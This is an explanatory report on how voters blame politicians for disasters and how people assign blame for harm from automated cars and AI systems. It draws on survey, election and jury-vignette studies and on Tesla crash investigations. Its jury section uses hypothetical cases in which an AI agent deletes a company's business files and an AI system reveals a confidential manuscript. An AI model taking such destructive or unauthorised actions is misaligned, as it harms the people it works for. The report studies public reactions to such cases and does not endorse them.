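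### Why prevention loses out

Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1 per cent over two election cycles cut disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending prevented about $49.4 million of damage within a single cycle, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent.

A flood barrier lasts longer than one four-year cycle, but it wears out, and future savings are worth less than savings now. With interest at 4 per cent a year and wear at 6 per cent, each cycle's savings are worth about two-thirds of the previous cycle's. These savings total about $15 for every dollar spent.

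The $15 is a loose estimate. The published standard error implies that a dollar prevented between about $1.60 and $13 of damage in the first cycle, so even the low end exceeds the amount spent. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and the next project would achieve less if officials paid for the most urgent work first.

On these figures, a president who spent $100 million on disaster relief would gain roughly 3,700 votes. Spending the same amount on preparedness would prevent about $1.5 billion of damage but gain no votes. Much of the benefit would arrive under a later president, and preparedness would also reduce the need for the relief spending that voters reward. A president who thinks only about the next election therefore has a reason to underinvest in prevention, even while knowing exactly how well it works.

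Spending changed as this incentive would predict. Inflation-adjusted federal relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding firefighting grants that mostly concerned terrorism. Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending one more dollar per person on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle, a total of $291 million, would have left the country about $4 billion better off.

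Votes may not explain the whole shift, since the government also turned its attention to terrorism after 2001. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave another reason in interviews. They said critics had focused on the government's failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, so the agency put more effort into responding to disasters.

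### Prevention that voters can see

Voters might ignore preparedness because they don't value it or because they never hear about it. Healy and Malhotra leaned towards the first explanation, writing that voters "seem interested only in the cure". They found no reward even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the main reason. Larger projects did no better than small ones, but they had no data on news coverage, and a large project can get as little publicity as a small one.

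*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, of whom 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would do the reverse. Participants then judged imaginary governors who were running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or on relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also increased the share of people who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

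A second survey in 2023 found a similar preference for prevention to the one found in 2021, when the COVID-19 pandemic could have made people unusually keen on it. When participants were asked what came to mind about disaster spending, before the survey had mentioned prevention or relief, 30 per cent wrote something about prevention and 33 per cent something about relief.

People can be more prudent in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballot measures on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed nine of the eleven that legislatures had put on a general-election ballot, or 82 per cent, against 75 per cent of all such measures. With so few measures, one more failure would have lowered the rate to 73 per cent. Timing also matters. Californians approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control and other preparations in 2006, the year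 after Hurricane Katrina, and supporters cited the hurricane in their ballot argument. Healy and Malhotra take the same vote as a sign that the public supports prevention only after a catastrophe has made the danger obvious.

There is a little evidence from the 2000 presidential election that voters reward disaster preparation. In the late 1990s FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in the counties that took part than elsewhere. People there may well have noticed the work and given the administration credit. But FEMA had chosen the communities, and Healy and Malhotra could not rule out that they differed from the rest of the country in other ways.

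The survey and the election results conflict less than they seem to. Gilens and colleagues told every participant what the governor had spent, and no participant had just received a cheque from the governor. In real elections, few voters know how much the federal government has spent on flood barriers in their county. People can also prefer prevention in principle and still vote for a president who compensated them for ruined crops. The survey does make it hard to argue that voters are simply indifferent to prevention, and it suggests that politicians could gain by publicising their spending on it. Many politicians may not realise this. Research that Gilens and colleagues cite found that state legislators wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief.

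### Governors who ask and presidents who refuse

American disaster law makes it fairly clear who is responsible for getting federal help. A governor must request a disaster declaration, which makes federal aid available, and only the president can grant or refuse the request. After floods in central Illinois in early 2008, for instance, Governor Rod Blagojevich requested a declaration for Livingston County and President George W. Bush refused.

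In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves (2011) used these decisions to separate the two kinds of blame. They studied county election results alongside the damage, declarations and refusals in the six months before each vote. The results covered governors seeking re-election between 1970 and 2006 and the president's party between 1972 and 2004. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points, with the effect of damage calculated for one example.

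| In the six months before the election | Governor's vote | Vote for the president's party |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 of damage per 10,000 people | −1.3 | −0.25 |
| A disaster declaration for the county | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| A request from the state that the president refused | +2.7 | −0.9 |

Voters punished both presidents and governors for weather damage. But a disaster declaration won governors enough votes to outweigh even the worst damage in the data, and won presidents enough to outweigh all but the most extreme damage. Both effects were larger for governors, which fits their larger role in handling disasters.

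When a president refuses a governor's request for disaster aid, voters' reaction to the official response is easiest to separate from their reaction to the disaster itself. The governor gains votes and the president loses them. Gratitude for federal money can't explain the governor's gain, because no money follows a refusal. General anger about the storm can't explain it either, because that should hurt both officials. The county as a whole seems to react to who asked for help and who said no. Individual voters need not follow aid requests themselves, because governors and local newspapers have every reason to publicise a refusal. Presidents lost more votes over a refusal when the governor belonged to the other party.

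These estimates are probably less precise than they look. A refusal applies to a whole state, so the dozens of counties in it aren't independent tests. Presidents also choose which requests to refuse, and Gasper and Reeves note evidence that they favor electorally important states.

The results also disagree with those of Healy and Malhotra, who found no clear penalty for damage and no reward to governors for federal relief. The difference may be partly because Healy and Malhotra counted dollars over three years, while the other pair counted decisions over six months. When Healy and Malhotra looked only at the last year before an election, their estimated penalty for damage roughly doubled.

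More recent data suggest that a penalty exists. In *Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences*, Choi, Noy and Sedai (2025) studied presidential elections from 1996 to 2020 and found that the president's party lost votes because of severe disasters, but that disaster declarations offset much of the loss. Partisan alignment affected the results more consistently than a declaration alone did.

### How long gratitude and blame last

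In August 2002 the river Elbe rose to 9.4 metres at Dresden, the highest level recorded there. The flood killed 21 people in Germany and forced more than 30,000 from their homes. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, whose Social Democrats were behind in the polls, faced an election on 22 September. His government sent 45,000 soldiers, started paying each affected person €500 within days, and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund.

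*How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) compared the 29 electoral districts affected by the August 2002 Elbe flood with the rest of Germany. Between 1994 and 1998, support for the Social Democrats rose by 4.6 points in both groups. Between 1998 and 2002, it rose by about 4 points in the affected districts and fell by about 3 elsewhere, so the flood and the government's response together added about 7 points. Monthly polls showed no gap between the two areas in July and a large one from August. Schröder's coalition kept its majority with 306 seats, four more than it needed.

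About a quarter of the gain lasted until 2005, when the party did 2 points better in the affected districts than it otherwise would have. By 2009 the advantage was between 0.7 and 1.3 points, depending on which other factors the comparison controlled for, and it was indistinguishable from zero when the comparison controlled for more of them. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard this as close to an upper limit for political gratitude, since governments rarely give so much money to so few people so soon before a vote.

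The comparison can't separate the effect of the flood from the effect of the government's response, because the same districts had both. If some residents blamed the government for the flood, the response alone gained it more than 7 points. But if people rally behind any leader in a crisis, some of the 7 points had nothing to do with what Schröder's government did.

*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025) raises the same problem. It examined American mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021 and found that incumbents gained more than 6 points when a disaster struck in the same quarter as the vote. Earlier disasters made no detectable difference. The paper attributes the gain to a brief rally around a visible leader, but its data record only when disasters happened, not how well each mayor coped, so they don't distinguish competent mayors from incompetent ones.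 Turnout also fell by 1.4 points on average after a disaster, so some of the apparent gain may come from a change in who voted.

There is less evidence on how quickly blame fades. Healy and Malhotra found a larger penalty for damage in the final year, which suggests that voters forgive or forget earlier storms, though the estimate was imprecise. They also cite polls from New Orleans after Katrina. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2 per cent put hurricane protection first. Concern probably faded, but the comparison exaggerates the drop because the first poll counted two choices per person and the second only one.

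No single pattern has emerged across countries. The review *The political dynamics of voter retrospection and disaster responses* quotes two 2016 summaries of the literature. One concluded that voters penalise governments for hazards beyond their control, and the other that voters hold governments to account. *Disastrous Voting*, a dissertation on elections in many countries, notes that most of the evidence comes from single countries and sometimes from single elections. It proposes that a disaster's effect on voting depends partly on what voters expect politicians to hand out and on whether foreign aid arrives.

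Much of the disagreement between studies could arise because a study that records only where disaster struck measures the combined effect of the damage, the government's preparation and its response. That effect on the incumbent's vote will be negative where help was slow and positive where soldiers and relief cheques arrived before polling day, even if voters in both places judge officials by the same standard.

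### Who took the blame for Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, researchers interviewed voters about the coming mayoral election. According to Gasper and Reeves, some said they didn't know whether the mayor or the federal government should have built better levees. The mayor did no worse in flooded precincts than in dry ones.

Forty years later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans again, and voters were still unsure whom to blame because federal, state and city officials had all made decisions before and after the storm. The federal government eventually sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast. The Republicans, who held the presidency, still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections, though many other things also hurt the party in those years. Healy and Malhotra suggest that news coverage of the chaotic first days had fixed people's opinion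 of the administration before the money arrived. If so, voters distinguish even between parts of the response, and late relief money doesn't make up for failures in the first week.

In May 2006 Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo tested what makes people blame one official rather than another. They surveyed 397 American adults from across the country, according to *Assigning Blame* (2006), a study record from START, a research consortium on terrorism. Participants ranked seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans. Some saw each official's party, some saw the job title, and others saw both.

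Seeing officials' parties led people to blame those from the other side. Seeing their jobs led to more principled judgments, based on what each official had been responsible for, and was the more useful information. A party label gives people some idea of the policies an official supports, but Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014) argue in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution* that it is less informative, and more likely to distort judgment, when people are assessing how a government performed in a crisis.

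The experiment has an advantage over the election studies because the researchers decided who saw which information. But respondents had to rank somebody first, so the rankings measure how they divided blame, not how much they assigned. The question about deaths and damage also combined the storm, the failed levees and the slow rescue, so someone who ranked the mayor first might have had any of these in mind.

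Officials also tried to influence how people divided the blame. National politicians made the self-serving claim that the state had delayed federal aid by failing to call for help. *Shifting the Blame*, an analysis of public opinion after the hurricane, found that people who followed the news more closely were more likely to believe that this failure had greatly delayed the aid. The link was strongest among Republicans, who had a political reason to accept the claim because their party ran the federal government. People who follow the news closely differ from others in many ways, so the coverage may not have caused all of the difference.

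## Experiments on who is blamed when an automated car or a chatbot does harm

After Katrina, people divided the blame among officials whose jobs had existed long before the storm. People are less used to assigning blame for a crash in an automated car. The person inside may have been steering or only watching while the software drove, and the company that wrote the software was not at the scene. Most of the evidence on how people assign blame in these cases comes from vignette experiments, whose results seem at first to conflict. In some, people blame the human driver more than the machine, and in others they blame the machine more.

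### When a human and a machine share control

Nguyen and colleagues cite five experiments from 2020, with 3,932 participants in all, in which a machine that shared the driving with a human received relatively little blame. In the basic scenario, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers while a backup driver monitors, ready to take over, and either can be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, steers while a human monitors it, whereas Toyota's Guardian monitors a human driver.

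The researchers described two kinds of crash. In a bad intervention, the main driver is steering safely until the backup wrongly takes over and swerves into the pedestrian, so only the backup has made a mistake. In a missed intervention, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup does nothing, so both have made a mistake. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. When the driver was a machine, they rated either the car or the company that designed it. The table shows average ratings from the researchers' statistical model of the first experiment, which had 786 participants.

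| What the driver did | Human | Machine, or the company behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistake, though the other driver did | 21 | 19 |
| Made the only mistake | 85 | 83 |
| Made one of two mistakes | 77 | 60 |

A machine that had steered safely until its backup overrode it still scored 19 for blame, about the same as a faultless human, so participants weren't singling out machines. Some of those points may come from the question about causing the death rather than from misplaced blame, since people can see a car as part of what happened without faulting it. Making the only mistake added 64 points, whether the driver was a human or a machine, so participants responded far more to error than to mere involvement.

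Blame for the human and the machine differed clearly only when both had made a mistake, and participants then rated the human 17 points higher. They were still willing to blame machines in general. In the second experiment, a fully automated car that hit a pedestrian received a blame score of 75.6, compared with 59.5 for the same steering mistake when a human was supposed to be monitoring the machine. A company could therefore avoid about 16 points of blame by giving a human the job of catching its software's errors, even if the human never caught one.

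Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The name comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside.

How much blame a human absorbs is uncertain. People rated the human higher every time, but the size of the gap varied. On a 100-point scale, it was about 17 points in each of the first two experiments and 11 points in the fourth, which had 375 participants. It was less than 3 points in the fifth and largest, which had 2,000 participants, and a difference that small would seldom change a verdict.

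People also put more of the fault on a human than on a machine when the machine has just handed that person control. Avery (2022) found this in two sets of experiments, one of them about a semi-autonomous car, which asked people eligible for jury service to assign fault for harm that followed a handover. When one human had handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally. Taking over a moving car at short notice is about as difficult in either case, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

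People may blame a driver even when they know the driver could hardly have done better. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, 250 participants assigned responsibility to a driver, a car and its manufacturer for a crash in which the automation failed and the driver had to take over immediately. Participants blamed the driver most, although they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to respond. Some justified this by pointing to the instructions in the car's manual.

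A court applying the negligence standard might reach a different answer. If drivers who have been watching a machine can't take over in time, a reasonable manufacturer would know this and design for it. Blaming the driver could then let a careless developer escape responsibility. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* acknowledges that 137 of its 250 participants had never driven a partially automated car and another 64 rarely drove one, so opinions may change as more people use these cars.

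Even people who cannot steer receive some of this blame. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, about accidents in fully automated cars. Participants held the occupant of a driverless car more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, although neither could control the vehicle. They may have thought that anyone who chooses to ride in a driverless car accepts some of its risks, although a taxi passenger also chooses to ride, and few people would say that the passenger caused the driver's mistake.

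### When the machine drives alone

People judge a machine more harshly when there is no human driver to share the blame. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 317 people five stories in which a driver makes a mistake and crashes. Each participant read only about human drivers or only about machines, in situations that were all simple, all complex or all novel. Most people would handle the simple situations without a mistake, and the complex ones added further difficulties. The novel ones required a driver to work out something unusual, such as whether to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

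Mistakes in simple situations received an average of 73 out of 100 points of blame per story, compared with 61 in novel situations and 47 in complex ones. This pattern roughly matches the negligence standard, because a mistake that almost any competent driver would avoid is better evidence of carelessness than one that good drivers also make. The published averages imply a very large difference between simple and complex situations, with a Cohen's d of about 1.6.

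Participants also blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes, but by a much smaller margin. The article gives two different test results for this gap, equivalent to a d of about 0.25 or 0.3. The comparison for simple situations alone was inconclusive. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, with 198 people, the extra blame for machines was closer in size to the effect of difficulty. The bias against machines appeared in both experiments, but only the larger one suggests that it is minor compared with the effect of how avoidable the mistake was.

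Several obvious explanations don't fit. Participants who read about machines said they had been more inclined to expect a mistake, which counts against the idea that people expect more of machines and so are more disappointed when they crash. They also thought the situations were harder for a machine than for a human, which should have made them more lenient. Trust in automated cars predicted how much participants blamed the machine, but accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in their answers.

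Part of the explanation may be that a driverless car draws attention to its manufacturer. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. The same jurors were more suspicious of injured individuals, and the research did not support the simple idea that juries blame companies because companies have money. A stricter standard for companies could be reasonable, since a manufacturer can test its software for years, while a human driver has a second or two to react.

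Professional judges show a similar bias. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich report that 967 judges assigned more liability for an accident to a self-driving vehicle than to one driven by a human. The judges also treated an injury as more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused it. A stricter standard of care for self-driving vehicles might justify the difference in liability, but not the difference in how serious the judges considered the injury.

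The finding about judges matters to developers because judges decide which claims reach a jury and help set the rules for later cases. However, the study's written cases gave the judges much less information than a trial's expert witnesses and weeks of argument would. Their answers therefore show how they lean before hearing such evidence, and that leaning may be weaker in their eventual rulings.

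### Why some experiments favour the machine and others the driver

The two groups of experiments mostly make different comparisons. The 2020 experiments compared two drivers in the same car, whereas Franklin and colleagues compared the driver of one car with the driver of another. A person can, without contradiction, blame a lone machine more than a lone human and still think that a human supervisor deserves more blame than the machine.

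How much control the human has also affects who else is blamed. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020) asked 396 people about collisions between pedestrians and cars that were manually driven, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. Participants rated the blame of the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. When the car was fully autonomous, they blamed the manufacturer and the government heavily. An experiment that let participants blame only the driver or the car would not detect this.

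The experiments also differ in how many parties made a mistake. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2021) studied cars in which a human and an automated system share control, as most of the 2020 experiments did, but they compared a crash caused by the automation with an equivalent crash caused by the human. The Society for Risk Analysis reports in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more. Liu and Du attribute part of the difference to people's stronger negative feelings about a crash caused by a machine. In their stories, no second driver made a mistake that could draw blame away from the machine.

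That does not fully settle the disagreement. The 2020 experiments also included crashes with a single mistake, where the ratings of humans and machines differed by only 2 or 3 points. The stories differed in other ways, including what each driver did wrong, and any of these could have affected the results.

The choice of accident can reverse the result. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* describes six accidents, each in one version with a human driver and another with a machine driver. People blamed the machine more in five of the accidents and the human much more in the other. A follow-up experiment linked this exception to how well the human driver could have foreseen the danger. People seem to judge each kind of driver by what it should have been able to anticipate. That judgment depends on what they believe machines can do, and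 those beliefs may be wrong or out of date.

An average over a few stories can't show whether people are generally unfair to automated cars. A researcher who chose mostly accidents that a human could have foreseen might conclude instead that people are unfair to humans.

### Crashes that the automated car did not cause

In most of these experiments, the machine made a mistake. A developer who fears being blamed without fault worries more about crashes that someone else caused, which are common. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that highly automated vehicles in the United States were rarely the main contributor to the crashes they were in.

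Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, argue that juries may hold a manufacturer liable even for a crash that another driver caused, because the injured person's lawyer can say that the automated car might have avoided it. Suppose a speeding driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi. Nobody would expect a human in the robotaxi's place to have seen the other car in time, but a jury may hear that the robotaxi had sensors facing in every direction and could have braked half a second earlier.

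The argument is persuasive because it is easy to imagine a machine doing better. It can also be correct, since software that spots cars running red lights might be cheap enough that leaving it out is negligent under Hand's formula. But being able to imagine a better machine doesn't show that a reasonable developer would have built it. Marchant and Bazzi rely on earlier lawsuits over vehicles, so they show how a claim could succeed but not how often jurors would accept it.

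In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants read about a human driver who had an AI assistant, and rated how responsible each was for what happened. When the car crashed with the assistant inactive, participants held the assistant far less responsible than the driver (Cohen's d = 3.5). When the car crashed with the assistant active, they still held it less responsible than the driver, but the gap was much smaller (d = 1.2).

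Judgements of responsibility also depended on the outcome. When the assistant was active and the car did not crash, people held the assistant and the driver about equally responsible. The assistant thus received a larger share of the credit for a safe journey than of the blame for a crash. This outcome bias favoured the assistant, at least relative to the driver, but participants were not asked about the company that made the assistant.

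In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a registered experiment with 4,200 participants, each participant acts as a judge in six traffic cases. The cases differ in whether a human or a machine was driving, whether the accident was preventable, and how much the injured person was at fault. This design can separate a general dislike of machines from a belief that machines could have prevented more accidents. If participants blame the machine more even for accidents they know were unavoidable, that belief can't be the reason.

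It can be hard to tell whether a developer contributed to a crash. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, the automotive safety specialist Koopman points out that a robotaxi that brakes unusually hard may lead human drivers to run into it from behind. Each of those drivers may also have been following too closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers on the same streets are hit from behind twice every million miles and the robotaxi four times. If its braking explains the whole difference, half of its rear-end collisions would not have happened with gentler braking. The developer would have helped cause those collisions even if every police report faulted the other driver.

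Koopman also warns against letting a company decide who was to blame when it holds crash data that nobody else can see. On the narrower question of rear-end collisions, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40 per cent less often than they did human drivers' cars. Waymo's braking therefore does not seem to be causing such crashes on balance, though another company's cars might behave differently.

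### When a generative AI system does the harm

Harm from a chatbot or an AI agent can involve more parties than a typical car crash, including a company that trained the system, another that sold it, a user who gave it instructions, and a victim who believed what it produced. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of their mock jurors two of four cases. In one, scammers use AI to clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and stage a fake kidnapping. The others concern a weight-loss plan, a confidential manuscript that an AI system reveals, and business files that an AI system deletes.

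Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system itself. Among those who passed the comprehension checks, 36 per cent gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. They did so more often when the company had contributed to the harm, in 40 per cent of judgments about the manuscript and 37 per cent of those about the deleted files. When the company had not contributed, they did so in 16 per cent of judgments about the fake kidnapping and just under 10 per cent of those about the weight-loss plan.

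Jurors thus blamed the AI more often when the company behind it had helped to cause the harm. But the cases also differ in other ways. An AI agent that deletes files by itself looks more at fault than an AI tool that a scammer uses, regardless of what either one's maker did. Jurors' views on whether the AI systems they use can plan or feel hardly predicted how much fault they gave the AI, so thinking of such systems as people does not explain the blame.

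Some jurors used the AI's independence to excuse the company. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the files and put no separate blame on the company, which had not been directly involved. Another juror, who had read the same facts, gave the AI 35 per cent but added that it could act only within limits the company had set.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

An American court can't make an AI system pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues therefore told jurors that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. The table shows the percentages of fault assigned by three jurors who had given identical answers about the manuscript.

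| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B scaled up the other parties' shares to total 100, keeping their proportions the same. Juror C moved blame to the victim and the user and reduced the company's share.

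Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's share goes to someone other than the company that deployed it. In the simplest version,

leakage = the AI's first share − the increase in the company's share.

This gives 0 points for juror A, 15 − 7 = 8 points for juror B, and 15 − (−10) = 25 points for juror C. Of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73 per cent) showed this kind of leakage.

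That figure probably overstates the problem because it counts juror B, who only scaled up the remaining shares to total 100. A stricter measure compares the company's second share with what scaling up alone would produce. Juror C would have given the company 40 ÷ 0.85, or 47 per cent, but gave it only 30, so 17 points still leaked. By this measure, 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent) showed leakage, of which 10 leaked to the victim only, 13 to the user only and 3 to both. People also tend to vary a little when they answer the same question twice. Nobody in the experiment divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so it is unclear how much of the 27 per cent is ordinary inconsistency.

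Leakage lets a company escape blame only if the AI's share belonged to the company. There are good arguments that it did. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees cause at work, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a company shouldn't avoid liability by having an AI do the same job. But a user who gives reckless instructions may deserve part of the blame that a juror first assigned to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues use a full transfer of the AI's share to the company as a reference point, without claiming that it is always right.

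The shift directly affects damages. If the victim of the manuscript leak had lost $100,000 and each party paid only its own share, the company would owe $55,000 under juror A's answer and $30,000 under juror C's. The victim would also recover less in total under juror C's answer, because juror C found the victim more at fault.

Under another rule, joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything owed from any one of the parties that share the fault. If damages were $100,000 and the company had 1 per cent of the fault, the victim 1 per cent and the user 98 per cent, the company could have to pay $99,000. When Nguyen and colleagues explained rules of this kind, jurors rarely changed their answers enough to cross the threshold at which payment would jump, and the few who did gave other reasons for the change. A developer's payment can therefore be far out of proportion to the blame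 jurors think it deserves, without any juror intending it.

The experiment used one company instead of a separate developer and deployer, so it can't show how people would divide blame between the two. Courts will sometimes have to make that division. Nguyen and colleagues point to a 2026 Colorado law that, in some discrimination cases about automated decisions, holds developers and deployers responsible in proportion to their fault.

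Other research suggests that people expect developers to help pay for harm even when a machine seems to be the culprit. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more. In another experiment, with stories based on well-known AI failures, people thought an AI's conduct was more wrong when it had violated a moral norm, but they did not extend this judgment to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. A developer could therefore receive little blame in a survey about who behaved wrongly and still be expected to pay for the harm.

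Real lawsuits over chatbots can't be added to this evidence as examples of misattributed blame, because the two sides usually disagree about whether the chatbot caused the harm and whether the developer was careless. A claim that a chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide, for instance, depends on what else was happening in that person's life and on what the company knew about its product's behaviour. The complaint and the denial show only that somebody blames the developer and that the developer disagrees. A settlement doesn't establish fault either, since the company may have settled to avoid the cost of a trial.

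### Facts that real publics do not have

Vignettes are useful because they settle disputed facts in advance. A participant learns in one paragraph who was steering, who made the mistake and sometimes whether anyone could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues also gave jurors a one-line description of each party's role in the harm, tested them on it, and excluded anyone who failed the test for both cases. Newspaper readers form opinions about AI companies without being tested on the facts.

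In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues asked 2,647 people about accidents and found that they blamed automated cars more than human drivers when the details were left out. Among the most important influences on blame were whether the act was intentional and what the study calls prevention effort. This is encouraging for a careful developer, since effort to prevent harm is close to what the law means by reasonable care. But people can give credit for effort only if they know about it, and early reports of an accident rarely describe a company's test programme.

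Participants also answer alone. Franklin and colleagues expect blame after real incidents to be more lopsided than the small differences in their data suggest, partly because journalists who share the same slight bias would write more articles blaming the machine. People who copy the majority view around them would also turn a narrow majority into a wide one. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. Publicity could also shift blame away from the machine if the first reports focused on a driver who was looking at a phone.

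Finally, participants can assign a manufacturer a lot of blame on a rating scale without having to stop using its cars, pay more for insurance or sit through a trial. The scale also prompts them to consider the manufacturer, which they might not have thought of themselves. Someone reading about a real crash may not know which company wrote the software, and some cars that people call "self-driving" were under a human's control when they crashed.

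## Cars blamed for crashes that their drivers caused

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in the Houston suburb of Spring, hit a tree and caught fire. Both men inside died. One body was in the front passenger seat and the other was in the back. The local constable, Mark Herman, told a television station that his officers felt very confident that nobody had been driving, "just with the positioning of the bodies". By Monday they were "100% sure", according to TribLive's *U.S. sends team to probe fatal Tesla crash with no driver* (2021).

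Herman did not say that software had been driving, and Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, had been on. But the early stories also described Autopilot and mentioned previous fatal crashes in which it had failed to spot a lorry or a barrier. Many readers would have concluded that Autopilot had driven the car into the tree.

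### How the story of the empty seat came apart

Within two days, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted that the data recovered so far showed Autopilot was off, and that the street lacked the lane markings that standard Autopilot needs. CleanTechnica's *Some Thoughts on the Tesla Crash In Texas* (2021) includes the post.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, released the first official evidence on 10 May. It reported that the owner's home security cameras had filmed him getting into the driver's seat (NTSB, 2021). Its investigators had also taken a similar car to the scene and found that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, would not work there. On 21 October the NTSB (2021) added that people had been sitting in both front seats when the car crashed.

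According to the final report of 8 February 2023, the driver's seat was empty because the driver had apparently moved to the back of the burning car after hitting the airbag hard enough to bend the steering wheel. *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (Krisher, 2023) reports that his blood alcohol was almost twice the Texas limit and that he had taken two antihistamines that cause drowsiness. It also reports that the car had reached 67 mph on a street where its cruise control would not have gone above about 30. Loveday (2023), in *NTSB*, writes that the data showed the owner had never used Autopilot in the car. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as speeding and loss of control by an impaired driver.

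The first official evidence against the police account took 23 days to appear, and the official finding took 662 days, or almost 22 months. It is less clear how many people heard the correction. Shepardson and Jin write in *U.S. probe finds no evidence of Tesla Autopilot use* that the police statement had prompted "widespread media coverage". Two news agencies reported the correction, Reuters in that article and the Associated Press in Krisher's. EVwire, a newsletter friendly to Tesla, claims that the correction received much less attention than the original story. That is plausible, but the claim rests on one writer's impression rather than a count of articles.

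Tesla was blamed for a crash that its software did not cause, but suspicion of Autopilot was reasonable at the time. The NTSB had already criticised the system for letting drivers stop paying attention, and neither Tesla nor the regulator had acted on its recommendations. Loveday reports that, besides the position of the bodies, the police had a relative's account that one of the men moved into the back as the car set off. Their mistake was to say they were certain before anyone had examined the steering wheel or the data. California's highway police made a similar mistake that year. They said that Autopilot had been on in another fatal crash and then withdrew the statement, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*.

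### A second crash near Houston

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front wall of a house in Katy, a suburb of Houston, and killed a 76-year-old woman who was standing inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the car's automated driving feature. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), Tesla's head of AI replied three days later that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

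The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supported Tesla's account 26 days after the crash. It states that the driver had engaged the feature but then pressed the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed. By the time the report came out, the driver was facing a manslaughter charge, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

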